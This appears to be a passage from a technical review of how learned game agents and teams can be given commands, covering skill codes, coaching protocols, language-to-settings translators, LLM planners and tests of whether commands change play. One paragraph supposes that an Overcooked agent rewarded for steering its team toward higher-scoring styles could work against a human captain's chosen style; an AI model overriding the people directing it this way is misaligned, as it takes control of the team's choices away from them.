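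The most direct way to test whether people can read the codes is to ask them to predict play. Volunteers would watch several matches under each of the four codes, then see a new situation and a code number and choose which of four clips shows what happens next. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If the discriminator identified the code 99% of the time and the volunteers scored 30%, the codes would differ in ways that people don't see.

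### What people have understood so far

Few studies have tested whether people understand learned codes in games, and none of the studies below asked people to predict a team's play from its code.

Rho and colleagues come closest to testing whether people can read learned codes. Five people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, used the learned skills to steer robots through mazes and push a cube, tasks that were not part of training. They read short tips on the controls and practised for at most five minutes. Each person tried each task five times, and the group succeeded in at least 84% of attempts at every task. This shows that people can quickly learn to use five or six codes when given tips. But the group was tiny, and steering one visible robot is easier than judging how a team's style will play out over a match.

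Two larger studies measured how well people played with an agent and what they thought of it. In one, 119 people played with the Overcooked agent that infers its partner's type. They scored higher with it than with two other agents and rated it more fluent and trustworthy than one of them, but they were not shown its codes. *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) grouped recordings of human pairs into strategies and trained a policy for each group. Its agent blended these policies to suit its partner. The 125 participants served more dishes with this agent than with a standard one in two of five kitchens. They clearly preferred it in only one kitchen, and preferred the standard agent in another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the differences may have been "too subtle to perceive".

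Work outside games gives some idea of what to expect. In *LIMIT* (2023), 37 people used coloured signals to guess the position of a missing phone, and they did better with signals that a program had learned than with a randomised set. However, that program was trained to convey information to people, whereas DIAYN's codes only have to be readable by another network. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), people adjusted the learned settings of image models, and those who couldn't work out what the settings meant fell back on trial and error. This would be slower for a football manager, who would need many matches to see the effect of each adjustment, whereas an image changes at once.

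### Combining learned codes with human labels

Designed settings have names from the start but cover only what the designers foresaw. Learned codes can cover more, but people have to work out what they do and repeat much of that work after retraining. Learned codes also have gaps. Rho and colleagues point out that their robots learn only the skills the game requires, so robots trained on boxing are unlikely to learn to handle objects delicately. Similarly, a football team that can win without counter-attacking may never develop a code for it.

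A designer can narrow the search without listing strategies by limiting the discriminator's input. Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the ant's centre of mass, so the codes had to differ in where the ant went, and this helped with a navigation task. For football, a designer might give it only the height of the defence, the number of passes and the side of each attack. Team B's trick would then earn no reward, because the input would leave out the defender's exact position.

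Language models can name skills after training. Rho and colleagues had one describe videos of each skill, then measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. Their skills scored about twice as high as the best earlier method's on two kinds of robot, and 28% higher on the robot arm. The descriptions could serve as draft labels for the keys, but the researchers didn't test whether they help people predict what a skill will do.

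People can also supply names during training. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person watches short clips and assigns each one to a category such as "running" or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. One part of the code specifies a category, and the agent earns extra reward for behaviour that fits it. The rest of the code has no assigned meaning, so the agent can learn several ways of running. With a code like this, a football manager could ask for a counter-attack by name and then try its variations.

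Simulated people supplied most of the labels in the experiments. In one trial, which used a point moving around a circular room with four target areas, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, although the resulting skills looked similar. Labelling clips of team play would probably be harder, since a counter-attack is harder to recognise than a point's position in a room. Hussonnois and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent learns only skills that are meaningful to people, so it misses some of the unforeseen strategies that make learned codes attractive.

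## Giving orders to several agents at once

An order to a team often describes how players should act together. In *COACH UNILANG* (Reis and Lau, 2002), a team ordered to press hard sends more than one player to challenge the opponent with the ball and several others to cover his possible passes and dribbles. If one player stays back, the opponent has an open pass and the players who obeyed are out of position.

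If each of five players independently obeys "press high" 90% of the time, all five obey 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, and exactly one disobeys 33% of the time. For all five to obey 90% of the time, each player would have to obey about 98% of the time.

Players may not fail independently. Five players might each obey an order to press 90% of the time. If they are copies of one network and all ignore the order in the same situations, the whole team presses 90% of the time, but this drops to 50% if no two players ever fail at once. A tester therefore has to count how often all the players obey together.

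### Three ways to connect a command to a team

| Arrangement | Communication needed | What a person can address |
|---|---|---|
| One network controls every unit | All observations in and all actions out, at every step | Whatever the command's settings describe, usually the whole side |
| Separate players share one code | One message to everybody when the command changes | The team as a whole |
| Each player has its own code | A message to each player whose order changes | Individual players |

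AlphaStar and the MicroRTS executor each use a single network to control all their units. Only that network receives orders, so no unit can miss one. The network must communicate constantly with the units, which is easy inside a video game, but robots on a real pitch would need a fast and reliable link to it.

MAVEN gives all its units the same code, and the football style parameters also describe a whole team. Each player has to work out its part from what it observes. For example, when all players receive the same "press high" code, one has to chase the ball while another blocks a pass.

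With a separate code for each player, a manager can tell one defender to stay back while the others press, but has to choose orders that fit together. Ibrahim and Fayad combine separate and shared codes. They give each possible action one score based on the player's own code and another based on the shared codes, then add the two. Their program chooses all the codes from the whole team's histories, so it needs information from every player at regular intervals.

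In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) gave each player a separate order in a game of collecting objects on a 49 by 25 grid. Each order is a map of where the player should work, either the whole grid or its left, right, upper or lower half. During training, a player earns a point for an object only if the object is inside the player's region.

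If each player can receive any of five maps, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sets of orders for four players and 5⁸ = 390,625 for eight. With random orders, training would need about 6.8 million episodes to have a 99% chance of covering every set for eight players.

Each player also receives the sum of its teammates' maps, which shows how many of them have orders to work in each square. A player that is free to work anywhere can use the sum to find neglected areas. In one example, the other players had orders for the left half, and the free player collected mostly on the right. The sum doesn't show which teammate has which order, so a player has fewer cases to distinguish. With seven teammates and five possible maps, there are at most 330 different sums. Counting the player's own map, that makes at most 1,650 cases, compared with 390,625 if it received each teammate's map separately.

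Takahagi and colleagues trained four players with separate networks, then copied one player's network to every member of a new team. Four copies earned 7% less reward than the four original networks. Five copies earned 4% less than five networks trained together. Three copies earned 13% more than three networks trained together, but those three networks had trained for only a third as long. For six and eight players, the only evidence is maps of where each player collected objects. Players ordered to the lower half mostly stayed there, while the free players concentrated on the upper half.

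The copies also followed their orders more literally than the separately trained players did. When several players had orders for the left half, the separately trained ones tended to divide it among themselves, while the copies each covered all of it.

### A learned coach

In these experiments, the orders stayed the same for a whole episode. *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents COPA, in which a learned coach updates each player's order during the episode. The coach sees the whole field and computes a strategy vector, a short list of numbers, for each player every T steps. Until the next update, each player acts on its own limited view, its memory of what it has seen, and its latest vector.

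The coach is most useful when the team's membership changes. Suppose only the best-qualified player should do a job. A fixed team can learn who that is by trial and error. If players come and go, each one needs to know who else is present but may not be able to see them.

The coach and the players train together on the team's reward. To keep the vectors informative, training also minimises

−λ₁ E[ log q(z | ζ, s) ] − λ₂ H(z | s),

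where z is a player's vector, s is the situation when the coach sends it, and ζ is what the player sees and does until the next update. The first term rewards vectors that a second network, q, can guess from the player's later behaviour, much as DIAYN's discriminator guesses a code. The second keeps the coach from always sending the same vector in the same situation. Both weights are small, at 0.001 and 0.0001 in the main test.

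In that test, players collect coloured resources, carry them home and catch an occasional invader. They differ in speed and in how well they collect each colour, and they see only nearby objects. The researchers trained teams of two to four players, then tested teams of five and six, as well as teams that gained or lost a player every 8 to 12 steps. The table shows the average reward. The message rate is the number of vectors sent, divided by the number that would be sent if every player received one at every step.

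| Team | Message rate | Five players | Six players | Changing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coach, local views | 0 | 97 | 115 | 66 |
| No coach, everyone sees everything | – | 157 | 180 | 114 |
| COPA, every four steps | 25% | 176 | 203 | 125 |
| COPA, fewer messages | 13% | 169 | 195 | 120 |
| COPA, fewer still | 8% | 149 | 175 | 105 |
| COPA, fewest | 4% | 109 | 131 | 81 |

COPA outperformed a team whose players could all see everything. Without the two extra training terms, it did only about as well as that team. Players without a coach barely improved when they could see everything once every four steps, so the benefit came from the coach's vectors and not just from an occasional wider view.

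The researchers also trained COPA with update intervals from 2 to 24 steps. An interval of four steps worked best, and they suggest that updating every two steps makes the players' behaviour less consistent.

To send fewer messages, the coach still computes new vectors every four steps but sends one only if it differs from the player's current vector by at least a threshold β. Cutting the message rate from 25% to 13% cost about 4% of the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the result falls short of the best possible by at most

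2(nηβ + κ) / (1 − γ),

where n is the number of players, η limits how much a change of vector can alter the predicted reward, and κ is the largest error in the learned predictions. With γ at 0.99, this is 200 times the bracket, which is probably too loose for choosing a threshold. It does suggest that larger teams may need a lower one.

COPA's results were less impressive in small StarCraft II battles. In one set, it won 26% of battles at a message rate of 25%, while a similar method without a coach won 13%. The researchers describe COPA's performance as still strong at a message rate of 4%, but it won only 14% of battles at that rate.

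### Putting a person in the coach's place

A person could also see the whole field but couldn't send orders fast enough. In the resource game, a team of five needs up to 185 vectors in 145 steps. The person would also have to learn what each vector does, since the vectors have no names.

The players have little reason to follow a bad order, either. They learned to use the vectors because the coach was pursuing the same reward. The two extra terms train the coach and the guessing network, and they don't reward the players for obedience. The players never learned to value a retreat that lowers their reward, even if a person orders it.

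Having the person command the coach might work better. The coach's network could take "press high" as an extra input and send each player a suitable vector every few steps. Training would still need a reward or a test for pressing, as it would for a single agent.

### Coaching languages in RoboCup

RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, tried named orders much earlier. In its simulated league, each side has eleven players, each controlled by a separate program. *An Empirical Study of Coaching*, by Riley, Veloso and Kaminka, describes a version in which each player acts ten times a second on a noisy, partial view. A coach program sees every player and the ball, but it can send only one message every 30 seconds, and each message arrives five seconds late. The coach can therefore send about 20 messages in a ten-minute match, during which each player makes 6,000 decisions.

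Reis and Lau designed COACH UNILANG for coaching such teams. Its terms include:

- tactics, which set things like the team's pace, risk and pressure, with "high_press" as the strongest pressure setting;
- formations, which give each player a position and a type, such as an aggressive defender;
- situations, which are conditions such as having the ball in the opponents' half.

A coach can change the whole tactic, one setting, or one player's position and behaviour. For example, the coach can choose the ready-made tactic "Counter_attack" or direct attacks down the left or right wing. But the players' programmers had to write the behaviour that each term triggers. Reis and Lau acknowledge that football has no generally accepted definitions of its standard tactics.

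In 2001, RoboCup adopted a different language, CLang, for its first coach competition so that a coach could work with players written by another research group. CLang uses if-then rules, such as "if we have the ball here and teammate 6 is far away, pass there". Reis and Lau report that none of the teams using CLang visibly changed tactics and that most participants found the competition "somewhat random". Reis and Lau were promoting a rival language, but later experiments also found that coaching had uneven effects.

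Riley and colleagues ran 630 games with different kinds of advice. The full set of advice improved the score in three of four pairings and made it worse in the fourth. Against one opponent, sending two teams the same formation helped one and hurt the other. They conclude that a coach has to learn about its own team as well as the opponent.

A team that already has a good plan may gain little from new orders. Coaching helped in the 2003 competition, which used teams that combined players from three universities and had little strategy of their own.

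In *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Reis (2022) describes how a human coach for his team, FC Portugal, chose the tactics, the formations and the conditions for changing them before each game. During the game, an automatic coach or rules known to all the players triggered the changes. FC Portugal won the coach competition in 2002 and came second in the next two years.

### Changing orders during play

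If half a team has switched from pressing to defending deep and the other half hasn't, a large gap opens between them. An early RoboCup team, CMUnited-97, avoided this without sending messages. According to *Dynamic Switching of Formations*, its players changed formation based on the score and the time left, which they all knew. This works only for changes the team has agreed on in advance.

Players who learn of a change from one another need a way to settle disagreements. In Stone's (1998) scheme, they compare when each last updated the formation and adopt the newer one. If the times are equal, they use an agreed ranking of roles to decide.

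Repeating an order makes it more likely that everyone receives it. If each of five players independently misses a message 10% of the time, all five receive a single message 59% of the time. Sending the order three times raises the chance that everyone receives it at least once to 99.5% (0.999⁵). But players who first receive it at different times will also switch at different times, unless the order includes a start time late enough for the last repeat to arrive.

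Even players who receive an order together may interpret it differently if they can't all see what it refers to. One CLang rule from Riley and colleagues applies only when opponent 10 is in a particular direction from the ball. It tells the player with the ball to pass to a certain area and player 11 to move there. If the passer can see opponent 10 but player 11 can't, the pass may go to an empty space. Orders that use fixed locations avoid this problem. Takahagi and colleagues' players see only a 7 by 7 area, but they know their own position on the grid, so they can find their region without seeing it.

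### Interrupting a learned team

In *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Marchesini and colleagues, 2026), a new instruction interrupts all players at the same time, whatever they are doing. Each player then chooses its next action with the instruction as an input. The instructions are in English, and a program issues them at random moments.

Interruptions can distort what the team learns. Suppose two robots are about to push a large box that earns 300 points when an instruction arrives to leave it alone. The expected future reward, V, might be 280 if they carried on and 10 under the new instruction (invented figures). Ordinary training would credit their approach to the box with only 10, so they might learn to avoid the box even when nobody has told them to. The correction adds

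γ[ V(h′, c) − V(h′, c′) ]

to the reward at the moment of interruption, where h′ is the history up to that point, c the old instruction and c′ the new one. The usual estimate of future reward, γV(h′, c′), then cancels out and leaves γV(h′, c). The approach gets credit for 280, apart from discounting, and the network learns separately what to do under the new instruction.

The researchers compared this with uncorrected training and with practising one instruction per episode. Each cell shows the score without instructions, then the share of instructions the team obeyed.

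| Training | Box pushing | Tool delivery | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 290 / – | 474 / – | 152 / – |
| Uncorrected | 271 / 5% | 359 / 92% | 4 / 93% |
| One instruction per episode | 268 / 6% | 454 / 86% | 104 / 99% |
| Corrected | 288 / 99% | 439 / 93% | 122 / 99% |

In box pushing, both robots have to give up the large reward to follow an instruction to go to the small boxes, and the uncorrected team mostly ignored its instructions. In the cooking game, the same team was penalized heavily for breaking instructions such as not to use the left cutting board, so it avoided the board even when it wasn't told to and couldn't finish the dishes.

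Lin and colleagues' claim that their method eliminates the trade-off between obedience and performance is nearly true for box pushing, but in the cooking game the corrected team scored 20% less than a team trained without instructions. The tests don't cover delayed or lost instructions, since every player receives each instruction at the same moment.

### Teams that include people

In a mixed team, human players also respond to what the learned player does. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, had 30 people play a three-player version of Overcooked, with two people and one learned player on each team. The learned player had been trained to steer the team through its own actions, and nobody gave it orders.

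During training, a network compares recent play with a collection of earlier teams and estimates how closely the play resembles each one. Each earlier team has a quality score from 0 to 1, and the current play's score is the average of these scores, weighted by resemblance. The agent earns extra reward when the current play's score rises. For example, if play resembles a team rated 0.9 and a team rated 0.3 equally, its score is 0.6. If the resemblance shifts to 80% and 20%, the score rises to 0.78, and the agent's bonus is proportional to the increase of 0.18.

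Sheng and Paleja report that their method leads to better team performance than competing methods. But an agent trained this way could work against a human captain who wants a style of play that usually scores lower, because its training rewards moving the team towards higher-scoring styles.

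## Turning a coach's words into commands

A football coach would rather say "play tiki-taka", meaning a style of short passes and long possession, than set ten numbers. There are two main ways to connect such words to the way a team plays:

- In the direct design, the policy receives the sentence itself, π(a|s, text), and learns what to do with it.
- In the translated design, a separate program turns the sentence into a strategy code ω that the policy already obeys, so the policy remains π(a|s, ω).

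The direct design is hard to combine with reinforcement learning because the reward program must determine whether the team obeyed the coach's sentence, which is difficult for commands such as "play tiki-taka" or "play on the counter".

The translated design avoids this judgement during training. Sun and colleagues trained their football policy on style parameters, so the policy never receives a sentence as input. The rewards for these parameters depend on things such as passes, goals and positions. The translator is trained separately on sentences paired with the right settings. Someone still has to decide which settings match "tiki-taka", but only once per example sentence, not for every practice match. A builder can also replace the translator without retraining the team.

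*Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps the direct design and uses a language model to help write the missing reward and to split each team goal into one sub-goal per player. The model generates a varied set of sub-goals before training starts, because querying it throughout training would be slow and expensive.

### The football style interpreter

Sun and colleagues call their translator the style interpreter. It uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and works in four steps:

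1. The language model reads the coach's sentence and represents it as a long list of numbers. The researchers froze this model, so training doesn't change it.
2. A small trained layer turns the list into a first score, Yᵢ, for each style parameter i.
3. The same language model reads a fixed description of the behaviour that each parameter controls. A second small network turns each description into a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ.
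4. The interpreter calculates each setting as ωᵢ = γᵢYᵢ + βᵢ.

In an invented example, a sentence has a first score of 0.5 for Pass, which has a scale of 1.4 and a shift of 0.2. The setting is then 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.2 = 0.9.

After training, each parameter has the same scale and shift for every sentence, because the descriptions and the language model never change. Only the first scores depend on what the coach said, though Sun and colleagues describe the scale and shift as a dynamic adjustment.

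The interpreter learned from 80% of a set of 8,600 labelled sentences, about 1,400 for each of six tactics, and the researchers tested it on the rest. One counter-attacking sentence tells the team to "strike swiftly with direct counterattacks when the ball is won back". The labels differ between tactics roughly as follows:

| Tactic | Typical settings |
|---|---|
| Positive Attack | Win, Goal and Formation slightly above 0.5 |
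| All-out Attack | Higher Win and Goal, more emphasis on possession, less on Lose Goal |
| Balanced Play | Everything close to 0.5 |
| Counter Attack | The deepest Formation, more emphasis on Lose Goal, some on Win and Goal |
| Park the Bus (defend with everyone) | Very high Lose Goal, very low Win and Goal, low passing and possession |
| Tiki-Taka | The highest Get Possession and Pass |

### Error and delay

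The researchers compared the interpreter with three earlier methods and with altered versions of itself. They measured error as the mean absolute difference between each method's settings and the labels.

| Translator | Error | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Style interpreter | 0.671 | 0.094 |
| BC-Z | 0.751 | 0.129 |
| Hill et al. | 0.923 | 0.032 |
| TALAR | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| Interpreter without scale and shift | 0.752 | 0.023 |
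| Interpreter with a larger language model | 0.629 | 0.785 |

An error of 0.671 is puzzling for parameters that run from 0 to 1. A translator that always answered 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5 per parameter, so an average error of 0.671 per parameter would be worse than that. The appendix doesn't explain the scale. Sun and colleagues may have summed the errors over all the parameters, which would make the average error about 0.07 for ten parameters, or they may have used a different scale. The figures can therefore be used to rank the methods, but they don't show how far off a typical setting is.

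The interpreter ranks first among the methods that use small language models. Its advantage over BC-Z, which used the same language model, disappears without the scale and shift. The other two methods' larger errors may be partly due to their use of BERT, an older language model. The larger version of Qwen reduced the error a little further but took eight times as long. That delay would hardly matter to a coach who gives one instruction before a match.

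All the test sentences describe the same six tactics as the training sentences. A much simpler translator could identify a sentence's tactic and return its average settings. Sun and colleagues don't report how well that simpler translator would work, so it is unclear how well the interpreter distinguishes a mild version of a tactic from an extreme one.

### Six tactics in self-play

To test the whole system, the researchers chose 30 sentences for each tactic and played ten matches with each sentence. The opponent was the same kind of team with randomly drawn style parameters. They then compared match statistics between the tactics.

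Positive Attack and All-out Attack both produced more shots and goals than Balanced Play. But All-out Attack won less often than Balanced Play, because the team conceded more goals and drew fewer matches. This is evidence that the team followed its commands, since a team unaffected by them would win about equally often under both. Under Park the Bus, the players stayed close together and drew very often. Tiki-Taka had the most possession and passes.

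The researchers also replaced the interpreter with three general language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B. The resulting play was broadly similar, so the differences between tactics don't depend on one interpreter. However, Claude's settings made Positive Attack more cautious, and Llama's led to more passing in Tiki-Taka. Sun and colleagues report that their own interpreter matched the intended styles better, but the team won less often with it than with most of the others.

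### Who decided what the words mean

Language models did most of the labelling. GPT-4 wrote the sentences, and the researchers checked them. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, rated how strongly each sentence called for each behaviour, and a program converted the ratings into settings. GPT-4 then judged whether the settings were reasonable, and the system generated new ones if they weren't. Human experts reviewed these replacements and a random 10% of all the labels. The researchers call the pass rate in this review exceptional but give no figure.

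A low error therefore means that the interpreter's settings are close to those that language models chose and that experts would probably accept. Labellers did not have to watch a match, which matters because a parameter's name can be a poor guide to its effect. In the single-parameter tests, the team passed more with Spacing at 0 than with Pass at 1. A labeller who reads "pass more" will naturally raise Pass, and an interpreter that lowered Spacing instead would count as wrong even if the coach preferred the result.

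The tests also don't show whether the system can interpret instructions from real coaches, who might use incomplete sentences or their own terms. Researchers could ask coaches to write instructions and then identify the tactic in recorded matches, without being told which instruction the team had received.

*F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used spoken orders from real players to control a computer teammate in Arena Breakout: Infinite, a commercial shooting game. The system translates orders such as "clear the second floor" into actions for a behaviour tree, a hand-written program that determines what the teammate does in each situation. In 100 sessions, players gave 2,550 orders and marked the responses as good or bad. At least two experienced players reviewed and corrected each bad response.

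The system was right 87.2% of the time when measured against these approved responses, and took about 0.6 seconds. The accuracy figure may be slightly high, because many of the approved responses were probably the system's own. Training on orders from the game mattered more than the size of the language model. It raised a small model's accuracy on the language step from 64% to 91%, while a model more than four times as large scored 81% without that training.

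Wei and colleagues trained a fast model to assign low confidence to unfamiliar kinds of order. The system passes these orders to a slower language model, which handled 402 of the 2,550 orders. The football interpreter has no such check and returns settings for any sentence, even one about the weather.

### Learning from people who follow orders

The direct design needs no reward if the policy copies people who are already following instructions. Hu, Gong and colleagues collected the MiniRTS recordings for this purpose in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019). In each of 5,392 games, a human instructor wrote orders but couldn't control any units. A human executor controlled the units and had to carry out the orders instead of trying to win. The instructor could warn an executor who didn't follow orders, and the executor could ask for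 clarification.

The recordings contain 76,045 instructions paired with the actions that followed. An average game has 14 instructions, each leading to about seven actions. About 50,000 of the instructions are unique, including "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south". The ten football settings cannot express a condition like "If attacked".

Each role has its own trained network. The instructor network chooses one of the 500 most common instructions or leaves the current ones in place. The executor network receives the game situation and the last five instructions. For each unit, it weights these instructions by relevance, because a unit may still be following an old instruction to keep scouting. It then selects an action type and a target for that unit.

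The table compares four executors, each of which played against the version without language. The penalty is the −log imitation penalty from AlphaStar's training, and lower is better.

| What the executor receives | Penalty | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 3.15 | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| One code per complete instruction | 3.05 | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| The words, ignoring their order | 2.89 | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
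| The words in order | 2.88 | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

Treating an instruction as a set of words helps the network apply what it learned about "build" and "dragon" to a sentence it has rarely or never seen. Word order barely affected the penalty, although it distinguishes "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon". The executor won 52.9% of its games when it received only the latest instruction, down from 57.9%.

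The higher win rate may reflect both good plans from the instructor network and good execution by the executor. The penalty is better evidence about the executor alone. Its drop from 3.15 to 2.88 means the executor assigns the human's actions about 31% more probability on average, so it gets useful information from the instructions.

Hu and colleagues also found faults in both networks. The executor sometimes acted without instructions, partly because people in the recordings had done so and partly because it hadn't fully learned how actions depend on instructions. The instructor sometimes gave impossible orders, such as attacking with a unit the player didn't have, and the executor then played poorly.

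A program can block some impossible orders before they reach the executor. In MicroRTS, Leenders and colleagues set preconditions that determine which commands are available in the current situation. They also prevent a repeated command from restarting its deadline while it is still active. Otherwise, a planner that kept repeating a command could stop it from ever timing out.

### Language models that plan during the game

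Besides translating orders, a language model can choose them. The main difficulty is speed. *STRATA* (2026), which divides command in the strategy game Red Alert among strategic, logistics and tactical agents, notes that slow language models can miss critical events in battle. One solution is to let a slow model plan while a faster program plays.

In *Adaptive Command*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a StarCraft II assistant that lets a player discuss strategy aloud with a language model. The model adjusts a behaviour tree once the player approves, and the player can still control units directly. Twelve people each played three games with the assistant and three without. The research team rated from 1 to 5 how well the assistant followed instructions.

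| Players | Games won without it | Games won with it | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four novices | 0% | 42% | 4.1 |
| Four intermediate players | 58% | 75% | 4.4 |
| Four experts | 100% | 100% | 2.8 |

Each percentage is based on only 12 games. The low rating for experts might mean that the language model misunderstood their more sophisticated instructions, or that the behaviour tree couldn't carry them out. The system was rated only as a whole, so it's impossible to tell which from the rating.

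*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no human coach. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, plans the game, and JEV, a much faster commercial model, picks each action from a list. Neither received special training for StarCraft II. GPT-6 typically takes 27.6 seconds to produce a plan, while JEV responds in 0.42 seconds. The game continues while GPT-6 plans, so JEV may make more than 20 decisions under the old plan before a new one arrives.

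Each plan sets targets for workers and bases, spending priorities, and conditions for attacking or retreating. JEV receives the plan as text, but the game code also enforces parts of it. If the plan is to save for a new base, the code can remove less important purchases from JEV's list, so JEV can't make them even if it would otherwise have ignored the plan.

The combined system won all four of its games against the three strongest built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest. It lost its only game against a harder opponent that has a vision advantage. JEV alone failed to beat a much weaker opponent in 20 minutes. It never built a second base, which costs 400 minerals, because it kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals when it made a decision. Planning is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but the researchers had also changed the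 action descriptions and the way the system handled orders, so they can't say how much planning contributed.

Planning helped less in small battles, where the combined system won 7 of 105 and JEV alone won 3. A shared plan didn't determine which unit should do what, and the game rejected 500 healing orders because another unit was already healing the same patient. Planning also accounted for 96% of the average model cost of $3.71 per full game.

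### Finding out which part failed

If a coach says "sit deep and break quickly" and the football team stands high up the pitch, reading the settings often shows whether the translator or the team made the mistake. If Formation is 0.9, for example, the translation is wrong, because higher values mean a more advanced position.

When the translator's settings look plausible, a tester can compare them with settings an expert chooses by hand. The team plays a batch of matches with each set against the same opponents.

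| With the translator's settings | With the expert's settings | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Team stands high | Team stands deep | Translation |
| Team stands high | Team stands high | Execution |
| Team stands deep | Team stands high | The expert misjudged what the settings do |
| Team stands deep | Team stands deep | Neither, as far as depth is concerned |

The last result says nothing about whether the team breaks quickly, which needs its own measure.

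With a live planner, the tester also needs to know when each step happened. The log of one *JEV-Star* victory shows a small departure from the plan. At 1:34, GPT-6 issued a plan for a second base at around 19 workers, but JEV didn't order it until 2:57, when the player had 22. Ma and colleagues cite this gap as a reason to inspect both the plan and the actions. Once the 400 minerals were available, JEV chose the base in 0.39 seconds, so it hadn't skipped the instruction. The delay probably came from earlier spending, and a faster action model would hardly have reduced it.

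Testing the translator and the team separately also shows which improvement would help more. If the translator is right 90% of the time and the team carries out 70% of correct settings, the coach gets the intended play about 63% of the time, ignoring cases where an error happens to produce it. A perfect translator would raise this only to 70%, while a team that always carried out its settings would raise it to 90%.

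## Testing whether a command changes play

When a team carries out 70% of its settings, some of those successes might have happened anyway. If it would defend deep in 60% of its matches without being told to, then a 70% success rate for "defend deep" means the command added only ten percentage points. Command fidelity concerns only the behaviour that the command causes.

### The success rate

A command's success rate on its own criterion is the weakest evidence of fidelity. In one set of MicroRTS games, Leenders and colleagues found that GROW met its criterion in 15 of 23 games and HARASS, which sends workers into the enemy's half, in 15 of 22. Despite these similar rates, GROW clearly increased the number of workers, while HARASS had no detectable effect on where workers went.

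A tester can improve on the plain rate by subtracting the rate under a different command:

effect = P(success | command) − P(success | different command).

Capobianco and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind with a simulated walking figure. The figure trained with their method held the requested arm pose and took steps of the requested length about 95% of the time. A figure trained without it never held the pose and got the step length right only about 5% of the time. These styles evidently don't arise on their own, but the comparison is between two networks, so it doesn't show how one network responds to different commands.

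Tests on robot arms show that a policy can complete many tasks without using its command. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested policies that receive a camera image and a written instruction. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of a standard set of tasks with the instruction and 69.1% without it. In most of these scenes, the image alone is enough to identify the task the robot practised there. In one group of tasks, the scene is always the same and only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. Removing the instruction reduced the success rate in that group from 97.9% to 10.0%.

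Fang and colleagues then gave new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%. Its gripper touched the right object for the new task in only 4.7% of trials, so poor handling doesn't explain most of the failures. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a similar policy trained and tested without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that had them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot made nearly the same movement when a string of random letters replaced its instruction.

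Deleting the command is an imperfect test, however. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, point out that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. A blank can therefore make an agent play worse even if its commands never contained useful information. Substituting a different valid command is safer. Liu tried both in a small game where one agent had to act on another's message. The receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with shuffled messages and 50.0% with none.

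### A table of commands against behaviours

A success rate measures only the behaviour the command names. A tester can instead measure the same list of behaviours under every command and put the results in a table, as Capobianco and colleagues did for their fighting agent in Horizon Forbidden West. The extract below shows average damage per battle. Ancestor's Return is a weapon, and the last column shows damage to machines the agent had stunned with shock.

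| Command | Melee | Traps | Skykiller | Ancestor's Return | While stunned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 198 | 1,917 | 325 | 215 |
| Melee | **1,772** | 63 | 17 | 25 | 17 |
| Traps | 0 | **2,285** | 35 | 30 | 212 |
| Skykiller | 0 | 0 | **2,527** | 0 | 102 |
| Ancestor's Return | 0 | 0 | 0 | **2,511** | 401 |
| Shock | 4 | 102 | 147 | 2,265 | **888** |

Each column has its highest value in the row whose command asks for that behaviour. By default (first row), the Skykiller already does three-quarters of the damage, so the command accounts for only a quarter of its style score of 1.00. Melee has a lower style score, 0.90, but nearly all of it comes from the command.

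The table also shows side effects. A user who asks for Shock gets an agent that fights almost entirely with Ancestor's Return, since damage can count towards both a weapon and a machine's state. The three styles for removing parts had a larger side effect. The agent removed about twice as many parts under these styles as under the others, but asking for one kind of part also made it remove more of the other kinds. The reward counted destroyed parts as well as detached ones, so the agent learned to fire explosive spikes that often took off several parts at once.

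An average over several training runs may not match any of them. Under the styles for machine states, each of Sony's five trained agents favoured its own mix of weapons, but the average looks like an agent that uses a bit of everything. Someone using one particular agent needs the table for that agent.

The differences in Sony's table come from the commands because the researchers assigned the commands, and each one faced the same machines in the same places equally often. A table compiled from ordinary play would be harder to interpret. For example, the MicroRTS selector issued RANGED in all 100 games against coacAI but seldom against most other opponents, so a table of those games would mix the effect of RANGED with the effect of facing coacAI.

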